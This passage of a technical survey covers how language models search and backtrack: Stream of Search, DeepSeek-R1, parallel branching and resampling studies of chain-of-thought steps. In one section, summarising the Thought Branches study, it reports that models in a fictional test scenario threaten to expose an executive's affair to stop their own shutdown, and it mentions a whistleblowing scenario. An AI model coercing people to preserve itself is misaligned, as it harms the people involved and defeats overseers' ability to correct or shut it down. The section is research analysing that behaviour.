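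The reply holds for writing but not for the Game of 24, which produced the most striking result for tree-of-thought prompting. It holds only partly for crosswords, because code can enforce the grid and test whether words fit together, but a model or a dictionary has to suggest the words.

When code can't judge a passage, a language model may well have to. But a model can judge twenty complete passages as easily as the branches of a tree, so the tree still has to beat simpler methods that use the same amount of computation. In Yao and colleagues' writing test, having the model reread and revise a single passage up to five times scored slightly higher than the tree.

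Using a tree is easier to justify when code can check a result but can't suggest good steps towards it, and when trying every possibility would take too long. This is often true of programming and mathematical proof. In these areas, a search can use the model to propose ideas and exact checks to test whether they are valid, although it still relies on the model's scores to choose which ideas to develop far enough to check.

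## 2024 to 2026: models trained to search within their own reasoning

In most of the systems described so far, a program outside the model stores the tree, collects the scores and decides when to go back. From 2024, researchers trained models to do all of this in one continuous text. The model writes an attempt, rejects it, returns to an earlier point and tries something else. Exact checks still matter, but mainly during training, when they are used to reward right answers.

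### Learning from written searches

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, suspected that language models search badly partly because their training text rarely includes useful mistakes. Most of it gives a finished solution without the failed attempts that came before. To test the effect of including those attempts, they trained models from scratch on Countdown, a generalisation of the Game of 24 in which the target varies between puzzles. Their version used four numbers and targets from 10 to 100.

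*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example of such a search, for reaching 10 from 2, 3 and 5. In simplified notation, it goes like this:

```
2 × 5 = 10   (left: 3, 10)
      3 + 10 = 13    no
      10 − 3 = 7     no
back to 2, 3, 5
2 × 3 = 6    (left: 5, 6)
      5 + 6 = 11     no
      6 − 5 = 1      no
back to 2, 3, 5
2 + 3 = 5    (left: 5, 5)
      5 + 5 = 10     solved
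```

The first product is already 10, but the player also has to use the 3. The model backtracks by copying the earlier state and continuing from the copy. The whole tree becomes one string, which the model learns to predict token by token like any other text.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model on 500,000 searches, which an ordinary program generated using 12 variations on breadth-first and depth-first search. Only 57% of the searches reached the target, and they kept the failures in the training data. They trained a second model of the same size on 500,000 correct solutions with no dead ends. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the one trained on solutions solved 25.73%. The first model had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per search.

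That was still slightly below the average of the programs it had learned from. Gandhi and colleagues then had the model retry its training puzzles and trained it further on its own correct searches. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by about 5 points, and a form of reinforcement learning raised it by about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of puzzles that the program generating the training data had failed to solve. They also solved about 4% of puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve. The 4% is better evidence that the models had found new ways to search, because another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of the puzzles in the first group.

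The length of written searches limits this approach. The model could handle 4,096 tokens at a time, but a search with five numbers can take 60,000. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses six numbers, and its training searches mark each return to an earlier state with the word BACK. About 12 million six-number puzzles have a solution.

Gandhi and colleagues expected methods like tree-of-thought prompting to remain more efficient on practical tasks in the short term. They thought search inside the model might work better in the long run because training can improve that search. They also suggested using trees of thoughts as training data.

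### Backtracking from rewards for final answers

Stream of Search needed an existing search program to write its first examples. Reinforcement learning can work without one if something can check the final answer. Wei and colleagues' survey of tree search explains that a reward in reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters and so affects how it approaches later problems, whereas a reward in a search only guides the work on one problem.

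*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way directly from a base model. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for code it ran tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between two tags. DeepSeek didn't give it examples of searches or grade its individual steps.

For each question, the model wrote 16 replies. The training procedure compared each reply's reward, *r*, with those of the whole group:

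A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 replies are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for each right reply and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right replies more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the model starts with a bad idea, writes "wait" and then succeeds with a better one, the reply gets the full reward, and training reinforces all of it, including the bad idea. If all 16 replies are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, so it has to succeed occasionally before it can improve.

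On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its replies became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare early in training and became common only after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a new reasoning pattern that the model developed. But at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum reply length, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the higher limit may explain part of the change. Word counts also don't show how often writing "wait" led to a better answer.

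DeepSeek's finished model, R1, went through further training, partly to make its reasoning easier to read. It solved 61.8% of a set of 2024 competition problems, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o replies barely improved its score, even though those replies total about 11,400 tokens, more than one R1 reply.

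DeepSeek concluded that independent samples are inefficient because they can't build on each other. Its comparison of R1 with GPT-4o supports this only weakly, since the two models differ in much more than whether they backtrack. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base as R1, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Repeated sampling also helped R1, raising its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7% with a vote among 64 replies.

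### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search

DeepSeek also tried training with Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by the method's success in Go. The model wrote tags to separate its reasoning into steps, and a second model estimated the value of each partial solution. The search used these estimates to find answers, which then became training data for both models, and the cycle repeated.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two obstacles to tree search. First, text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each state, which could leave it stuck among mediocre options. Second, the value model guided every step of the search, but training it to make such fine judgements was hard, so the value model and the model generating the text did not keep improving each other.

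DeepSeek gave similar reasons for not rewarding individual steps with a process reward model. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. A model trained against a learned scorer also tends to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Anyone building a tree of thoughts has to decide what counts as a step and how to judge it, and rewarding only the final answer avoids both decisions. DeepSeek added that its failures didn't prove the methods unworkable, and that tree search with a good value model can still improve the answers of a model that has already been trained.

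*DeepSearch* (2025) brought Monte Carlo tree search back into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It cuts the text every 256 tokens, which avoids having to define a step. Solutions are limited to 16,384 tokens, so a path has at most 64 segments. In tests of segment lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, 256 gave the best balance of coverage, stability and compute use. Longer segments made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution.

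### Which models learn to backtrack

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues investigated this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), using two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores on Countdown and received identical training, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

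The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviors in the models' replies: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before the training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. When the examples instead contained blank reasoning or placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama had apparently lacked the habits themselves, and neither extra tokens nor correct solutions could replace them.

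Filtering a collection of mathematical web pages for these habits and training Llama on the result had the same effect, so the first result is less likely to have come from practice with Countdown. But the experiment covered only one game and two small models, and it relied on another model to identify the habits.

After Llama was trained on examples of all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking, while the other two faded. Earlier in its training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one combination after another until one worked, without commenting on any of them.

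### One long search or many short attempts

Stream of Search compared one long search with one short solution, so the better model also used far more computation. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gave both approaches the same amount of computation. It trained one model on written depth-first searches and another on only the correct path from each successful search. The first model made one long attempt at each puzzle, while the second made many short attempts and was counted as solving the puzzle if any of them was right.

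Equal computation isn't the same as an equal number of tokens, because each new token requires the model to process its connections to all the earlier ones. For a text of *T* tokens, the cost of each layer of the network is

c × T + d × T(T + 1) / 2

where *c* and *d* depend on the model's size. For the main Countdown model, *c* is about 2.2 million and *d* is 512. A search of 4,096 tokens therefore costs as much as about 23 solutions of 256 tokens, although 16 such solutions would contain the same amount of text.

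On Countdown, the direct model did better than the searching model at every budget. With its full 4,096 tokens, the searching model solved 102 of 200 puzzles. On hard Sudoku puzzles, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, the searching model did consistently better.

Qin and colleagues found two weaknesses in the searching model on Countdown. It had learned the inefficiencies of its teacher, the depth-first program, and tended to make more mistakes on the puzzles where that program did. The direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. The searching model also wrote out steps it could have worked out without writing. When they retrained it on searches that skipped one step, it solved 124 puzzles, about as many as the direct model at equal computation.

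The different result on Sudoku seems to come from the depth of the tree. A Countdown solution takes three moves, while these Sudoku puzzles have 50 or more empty cells. As with pruning, the risk of error builds up with depth. With a 90% chance of getting each step right, a direct attempt at 50 steps would succeed only 0.5% of the time, but a model that can backtrack doesn't have to get every step right the first time.

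To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown puzzles, which made the tree deeper. The direct model's lead shrank and, at some budgets, disappeared. In Sudoku, filling in ten more cells reduced the searching model's lead for models with 38 million parameters, but the result for a smaller size was unclear.

The direct model's success on Countdown also depends on a checker that can pick out the correct attempt. When Qin and colleagues chose the answer by majority vote instead, making many attempts worked hardly better than making one. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer short attempts on a problem with no checker.

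After reinforcement learning, the searching model improved at every budget and solved nearly 70% of the Countdown puzzles, compared with 57% for the program that had written its examples. The direct model also improved greatly, solving just over 40% at the first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that further sampling added little. The models were tiny and trained on only one kind of puzzle, so the figures don't apply to general-purpose models. The experiment still shows that learning to backtrack can waste computation on shallow problems, even if it helps on deep ones.

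### Models that open their own branches

When a model writes a search as a single text, the whole search has to fit into one context window, and the model has to write the branches one at a time. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a model to split its work into branches that run at the same time. The model can write a *spawn* command with a short message for each new branch, and software then starts a copy of the model on each message. The copies don't receive the rest of the original text or each other's work. Each copy finishes with a *join* command containing the text to report back, and the model continues the original text with those reports added.

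This design looks like tree-of-thought prompting, but the model itself decides when to branch, how many branches to open and what information each one gets. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) follows the same design and distinguishes it from self-consistency because the branches open and rejoin within a single line of reasoning.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on Countdown with four numbers, using models of 228 million parameters. As in Stream of Search, a program wrote the first training examples, and reinforcement learning followed. The comparison model wrote its search as one text.

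| What the two methods had in common | One written search | Model opens branches |
|---|---|---|
| Context window of 4,096 tokens | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| About 20,000 tokens in total | 66.6% | 80.1% |
| About 5 seconds per puzzle | 57.3% | 75.2% |

The second row is the fairest comparison. There, the written search gets seven attempts, and the answer is decided by majority vote among those that found a solution. In the first row, each branch has its own context window, so the branching model can use many more tokens overall. The figures in the last row come from a server with eight processors, where the main text used one and the branches could use the other seven. With fewer than 4,000 tokens in total, the branching model did worse because it used some of them to organise the branches.

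Pan and colleagues compared their model only with others trained on written searches. Even with eight attempts at each puzzle, where one correct attempt was enough, those models solved only 68.4% of the puzzles. Pan and colleagues didn't test short direct solutions, which did best on this game in Qin and colleagues' experiments.

Reinforcement learning raised the branching model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4% and its average number of branches from 6.1 to 8.2. But when Pan and colleagues made the model open ten branches, it scored 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after it, which shows that the training had made the model search more without improving how well it searched.

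AI labs have described parallel reasoning in their commercial models in much less detail. In February 2025, Anthropic reported experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet that sampled many lines of reasoning and chose among them by a vote or a learned scorer, a design close to self-consistency. When Google released its Deep Think mode for Gemini 2.5 in August 2025, it said the mode generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before answering. Google didn't explain in the announcement how Deep Think compares these ideas, so its similarity to self-consistency is unclear.

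### Puzzles without a tree

By 2025, reasoning models could solve many Game of 24 puzzles without outside help, though not reliably. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested three of these models on an easier and a harder set of puzzles.

| Model | Easier games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% |

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 4% of Yao and colleagues' games with a chain of thought. The puzzles differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the later models learned in training to do much of what the external tree once did. These models are more than a year old, so their scores on the harder games are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

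Recent tests of those models mostly use other puzzles. On the grid puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved none of 300 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60. In *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of a sample of human-written puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. Ciphers were among the hardest kinds for nearly every model. Many puzzles in this collection depend on wordplay or on guessing what the author had in mind, and a search program has no obvious way to check whether a partial answer could lead to the solution.

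A tree still makes a large difference for models without this training. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 9% of its Game of 24 puzzles with a chain of thought and 88% with a tree. But in *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 99.2% of another set of games when a selector chose suitable perspectives for each problem. The selector chose an average of 1.13 perspectives per problem, so most puzzles needed no branching.

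We have little good evidence on whether asking a reasoning model to imagine several branches still helps. *StyleBench* (2025) compared tree-of-thought with four other prompting styles, and its case study included a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 120B. But the case study used only one puzzle, with the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10, and counted "no solution" as a correct reply. The puzzle has a solution, (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2 = 24, which two of the models found. The smallest model replied "no solution" four times out of five and so received the highest score.

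Developers have generally advised leaving the method to the model. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, it recommended short, direct prompts and advised against asking for step-by-step reasoning, because the models already do this. For some of its own tests, DeepSeek removed the worked examples from the prompts because examples with a chain of thought might lower R1's scores. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling a reasoning model to think hard and giving it a larger thinking budget. None of this advice rules out sampling several answers and comparing them, which helped R1 considerably.

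### Where outside search persists

Researchers still often use search trees run outside the model, and the Game of 24 is still a standard test for them. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) has a model propose up to five moves at a time, much as Yao and colleagues did, and changes only the rule for choosing which state to expand. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) solved 81% of its puzzles, using about 15,300 tokens per puzzle. A model can write a few lines of code that solve these puzzles almost instantly, so the results are useful for comparing search methods, but tree search isn't a practical way to play the game.

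Several newer systems rely more on exact computation. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that searches forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24. For instance, a forward branch that reaches 4 and 6 matches a backward branch that works out that 4 × 6 makes 24. A program finds these matches without calling the model. The system solved every puzzle in its test, while a comparable method that searched only forwards solved 93.7%.

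*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) borrows a technique from classical planning that discards states containing nothing new. By its calculation, this could remove 88.2% of the states in an average Game of 24 puzzle. That figure describes the puzzles, and a model that has to judge novelty may discard the wrong states.

In mathematics and programming, where a program can check results, Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search often improves results by 10% to 40% over a single greedy reply, which is a weak baseline. They also describe using outside search to find good solutions for training data. After that training, the model that users receive writes its own reasoning without the tree.

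### What a reader loses

A reader of R1's reasoning can see failed attempts that a short answer would leave out, but the text isn't equivalent to the record a search program keeps.

| | Stored tree | Search written as one text |
|---|---|---|
| Where a branch starts and ends | The program records it | The reader has to judge from the wording |
| Alternatives considered | Listed under each state | Only those the model wrote down |
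| Why a branch ended | A score and a fixed rule | A remark, or nothing |
| Rejected branches | The program can leave them out of later prompts | They stay in view and can affect later steps |

The first difference already makes backtracking hard to measure. DeepSeek counted words, and *Cognitive Behaviors* used another model to label the text. Either method can count a habitual phrase as a change of approach, or miss a change that the model doesn't announce.

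The missing scores are a greater loss, because a reader can see that the model skipped a branch but can't see why. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues wrote out the states, the backtracking and the checks against the target, but deliberately left out the value of each state and the reasons for pruning. They hoped the model would develop better judgements of its own if the text didn't prescribe them.

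It is also harder to isolate what a step depends on when all the earlier text, including rejected branches, is still in the model's context. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the state of the problem, the solver's beliefs about it and the written trace. They argue that a trace can let readers inspect parts of the process without accurately reporting either the problem's state or the solver's beliefs.

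Adaptive Parallel Reasoning restores some of the separation between branches, because each branch is its own text with a known input. But in the Countdown experiments the branches returned only successful paths, so the main text does not show what the failed branches contained. If a developer saved every branch, the record would resemble a stored tree without the scores.

Some models can search without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons through a series of internal states instead of text. The study tracked the model's preferred answer at every step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option for at least three steps and later switched to another. It was more accurate in those cases than in the rest, although only 52% of the switches led to the correct answer. None of the switches appeared in any text,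 so detecting them requires access to the model's internal states.

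## 2024 to 2026: resampling branches to find the steps that matter

A search program generates several continuations from a state and keeps the best ones. Researchers can study a model the same way if they keep all of the continuations. In this method, called resampling, they hold a text fixed up to some point, have the model finish it many times, and count the final answers. Then they do the same from one step later. If the counts change, the step between the two points affected which answers the model was likely to reach. Resampling treats a chain of thought as one path through a tree of texts that the model could have written.

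A stored tree of thoughts doesn't provide this measurement, because the program stops developing the branches that the evaluator scored poorly. Resampling is closer to how some developers label training data for step scorers, by completing a partial solution many times and counting the successes. But here the purpose is to find out how much each step affected the answer.

### Single words that change the answer

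In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for places where a single token decides the outcome. They had GPT-3.5 write one reply to each question. At every position in the reply, they took up to ten of the most likely tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model write 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. This gave them a probability for each answer at every point in the text, and they used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes.

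In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At first, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on that date in 1967. Continuations with "Robin" in that position ended very differently. The model's probability for its eventual answer rose from about 40% at the first token to almost 100% at the last, so its final confidence did not show how easily the reply could have ended differently.

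It makes sense that a name would have this effect, but some of the deciding tokens looked trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer changed depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

These changes were more common on some tasks than others. The test found at least one in 63% of replies on a task that required joining the last letters of four names, 43% on MMLU questions, 27% on GSM8K, 7% on short stories and 0% on a simple coin-flip puzzle. These percentages are rough because each task had only 30 replies.

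A reply with no abrupt change could still be unstable, because small risks add up over many tokens, as they do over the levels of a tree. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that replies had, on average, a 13% to 33% chance, depending on the task, of avoiding every token that would greatly change the likely answers. They suggest that a tree search could use such tokens to decide where to branch.

### Measuring the effect of one sentence

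Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer, which makes it expensive to test every token. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested whole sentences instead. For each sentence in a chain of thought, they did the following:

1. They kept the sentence and had the model write 100 continuations after it.
2. They cut the text just before the sentence and had the model write 100 continuations from there, each starting with a new sentence.
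3. From the second set, they used only the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original. A small language model judged the similarity.
4. They compared the final answers in the two sets.

The third step is needed because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and those continuations show little about what would happen without that sentence.

To compare the answers, Bogdan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the possible answers, it is

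D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.9 with a step kept and 0.6 with it replaced, and all other replies give answer B. With the kept distribution as *P*,

D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

The result depends on the order of the two distributions. Bogdan and colleagues' formula puts the replaced distribution first, which gives 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, for the same change. The result also depends on the starting point, since a drop of the same size from 0.65 to 0.35 gives only 0.19 in either order. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a step that helped from one that hurt.

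### Plans and changes of direction

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as recalling a fact or doing a calculation.

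Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back to reconsider something had the largest effect on the final answer. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, but mattered less. Once the model has decided what to calculate, it usually writes much the same calculation each time it continues from that point.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero, so the answer is 19. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. It rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. That sentence started the calculation that led to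 the answer, though it contains no part of the answer itself.

The truncation tests of 2023 would have missed this because they made the model answer immediately after each cut. Just after the thirteenth sentence, the model had not yet converted anything, so an immediate answer would still be wrong. When Bogdan and colleagues forced immediate answers at every sentence, calculations appeared to matter most. Resampling shows the effect of the decision to calculate because it lets the model carry out the plan.

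The method can also measure how one sentence affects a later one. Another problem asked how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counted 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89, and then wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This remark made a later sentence proposing to go through each step again 32 percentage points more likely. Despite the extra checking, the final answer was wrong because the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.

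Bogdan and colleagues looked for supporting evidence inside the network. Some of its components, called attention heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which were often plans, doubts and checks. Disabling 512 of these heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 others reduced it to 37%. However, the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences.

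An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern of important sentences on the same ten problems. The model solved each of these problems only some of the time. If it always solved a problem, no sentence could have much effect on the answer by this measure.

### Why hand-written edits can mislead

An unchanged answer was hard to interpret in the 2023 corruption tests. Another model wrote the inserted errors, so the tested model may have ignored them because they were out of place. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such edits with sentences that the tested model might have written at that point.

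The researchers used a fictional scenario that others had designed to provoke misconduct. The model plays Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. Alex learns from the company's emails that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. In some replies, the model threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. A second scenario concerned whistleblowing.

Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were hand-written, and others came from another model's reasoning or from a different text by the same model. For the resampled version, they had the model write many next sentences at the chosen point and selected those with the intended meaning. The table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence or changed its plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged it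 but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different text | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In one case, the model had just written that only Kyle could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went on to quote an email about Kyle's keycard without addressing the doubt.

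The difference in final outcomes was much larger than the table suggests. Insertions from the first three sources had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some of the intended meanings they eliminated the behaviour.

Resampling is the fairer test because the replacement fits the text before it, so the model is less likely to respond to it as out of place. Resampled sentences may also refer more specifically to the situation, which could account for part of their effect. However, resampling can test only alternatives the model would plausibly write. If a model never expresses doubt at some point, resampling can't show what effect doubt would have there.

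### Steps that come back

Removing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove the idea, because the model may generate it again a few lines later. Comparing final answers would then make the idea seem unimportant, even though both sets of continuations contained it.

Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling repeatedly. Whenever the content reappeared, they cut the text at that point and had the model continue again. They measured the content's persistence by how many rounds it took until it no longer reappeared. To measure its importance, they used only continuations in which it never reappeared.

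They applied this to four reasoning models in the blackmail scenario, with 20 chains per model and 100 continuations per sentence. The chains often contained statements that look like a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival", but these disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than for any other type of sentence. Removing them changed the outcomes by a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 would be a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one to email Kyle about the affair, had more effect. The simpler measure, which ignored restatements, had rated all types of sentence about equally.

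These results suggest that writing about survival didn't cause the models to commit blackmail. Self-preservation could still be a cause, because the prompt describes the coming shutdown and the models could respond to that without writing about it. Macar and colleagues caution that their method doesn't examine the models' internal states.

### Misleading steps and ignored conclusions

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an inserted step should change the answer. They tested six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and on an easier set of factual ones. The inserted step restated the answer options with an error, in one version by relabelling them so that the old option A became B and so on.

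A model passed if it pointed out the error and kept its answer, or if it accepted the step and changed its answer to match. It failed if, for example, it seemed to accept the new labels but still gave the old letter. On GPQA, the models passed between 46% and 58% of the time. They did better when the inserted step was worded as a reconsideration rather than an ordinary next step. With relabelled options, the pass rate for Alibaba's QwQ-32B rose from 40% to 69%. The advantage was less consistent on the easier questions, where three models did slightly worse with one kind of reconsideration.

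This agrees with Bogdan and colleagues' finding that changes of direction matter more than routine steps. But Xiong and colleagues inserted text that the models hadn't written, so some of the failures may come from the poor fit that Macar and colleagues described.

Reasoning models usually write a long draft, then a short explanation and an answer for the user. In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the draft. When they added a sentence naming a different option, the final answer on GPQA matched that option only 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. When they also added an argument for the new option, the range was 20% to 54%.

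Ignoring an unsupported last line after pages of argument for another answer is often sensible, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it can improve accuracy. But someone who reads the draft's conclusion can't be sure what the model will answer. The short explanation a model writes before its answer can also change that answer. Most models matched the altered conclusion more often when they had to answer immediately. In one example, QwQ's draft ended with B as the answer, and the model answered B when it had to respond at once but A when it could write an explanation first.

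Reinforcement learning may make this worse. Skywork-OR1, one of the models tested, was made by training another of the tested models further with reinforcement learning. On the factual questions, its answers matched the altered conclusion 50% of the time across all versions of the experiment, compared with 82% for the model it came from.

### Self-checks that leave the answer unchanged

DeepSeek called the point at which its model began to stop and re-examine its work an "aha moment". In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such checks and other steps affect the answer. They changed the numbers in a step by 1, 2 or 3 rather than resampling it, or deleted the step if it had no numbers. They then made the model answer immediately and recorded how much its confidence in its original final answer changed.

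They ran this test with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too. The second version can detect a step that could produce the answer alone but isn't needed while the others are correct. The score is the average of the two changes:

score = ½ × (|a₁ − a₀| + |b₁ − b₀|)

Here *a* is the model's confidence with the earlier steps intact, and *b* is its confidence with them altered. The subscript is 1 if the step itself is unchanged and 0 if it is altered. Suppose altering a check lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.98 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.70 to 0.20 when they have been altered to contain errors. The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255, and nearly all of it comes from the second case, where the model uses the check because the earlier steps are wrong.

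On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Some of these steps were self-checks. One model worked out that the side of an octagon was 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14, then wrote "Wait, but let me compute 10√2−10 more accurately" and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

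Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps and having the model answer from the rest preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on 300 chains that they had shortened in this way. Its accuracy on held-out problems stayed at 88%, and its average length fell from 732 tokens to 488. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third, to 67% of the original length.)

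However, a step with a low score may still have influenced the reasoning. The test has the same limitation as truncation because the model has to answer immediately. The decision to convert 66666 to decimal would probably score near zero, since the model couldn't yet give the right answer with or without it. A plan can also become unnecessary once the model has carried it out and written down the results. Resampling measures whether a step changed what the model wrote next, whereas this score measures whether the answer still depends on the step's content at that point. Zhao and colleagues call their method an approximate probe and note that it focuses on mathematics.

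They could also control whether a model used a step. They calculated the average difference between the network's activations on high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then tested cases where a model had ignored its own correct check and answered wrongly because of errors they had planted earlier. Adding the difference to the activations during the check corrected up to about 51% of these answers. The text of the check was the same with or without this addition, so a reader couldn't have told from it whether the model was using the check.

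### Predicting success from the shape of a chain

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, converted finished chains into trees and tried to predict from them whether the answer was right. They collected reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on programming tasks, including predicting the output of a short Python function (the CRUXEval benchmark) and filling in a missing block of code (SAFIM). To make the tasks harder, they linked two or three programs so that the output of one was the input to the next.

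A program split each chain into segments. Another language model then attached each segment to an earlier one, as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing. The researchers recorded features of the resulting tree, such as its depth, number of nodes and how much it branched, and features of the text, such as its length and the variety of its vocabulary. They trained a simple classifier on single-program tasks to learn which features went with correct answers.

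They report accuracies of up to 89%. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome at each level. The baseline is calculated from the success rates that Fang and colleagues report for each model.

| Task | R1: classifier | R1: constant guess | QwQ: classifier | QwQ: constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, one function | 88% | 94% | 89% | 83% |
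| CRUXEval, two | 75% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| CRUXEval, three | 73% | 79% | 74% | 72% |
| SAFIM, one program | 79% | 69% | 79% | 51% |
| SAFIM, two | 83% | 83% | 74% | 87% |
| SAFIM, three | 81% | 84% | 71% | 91% |

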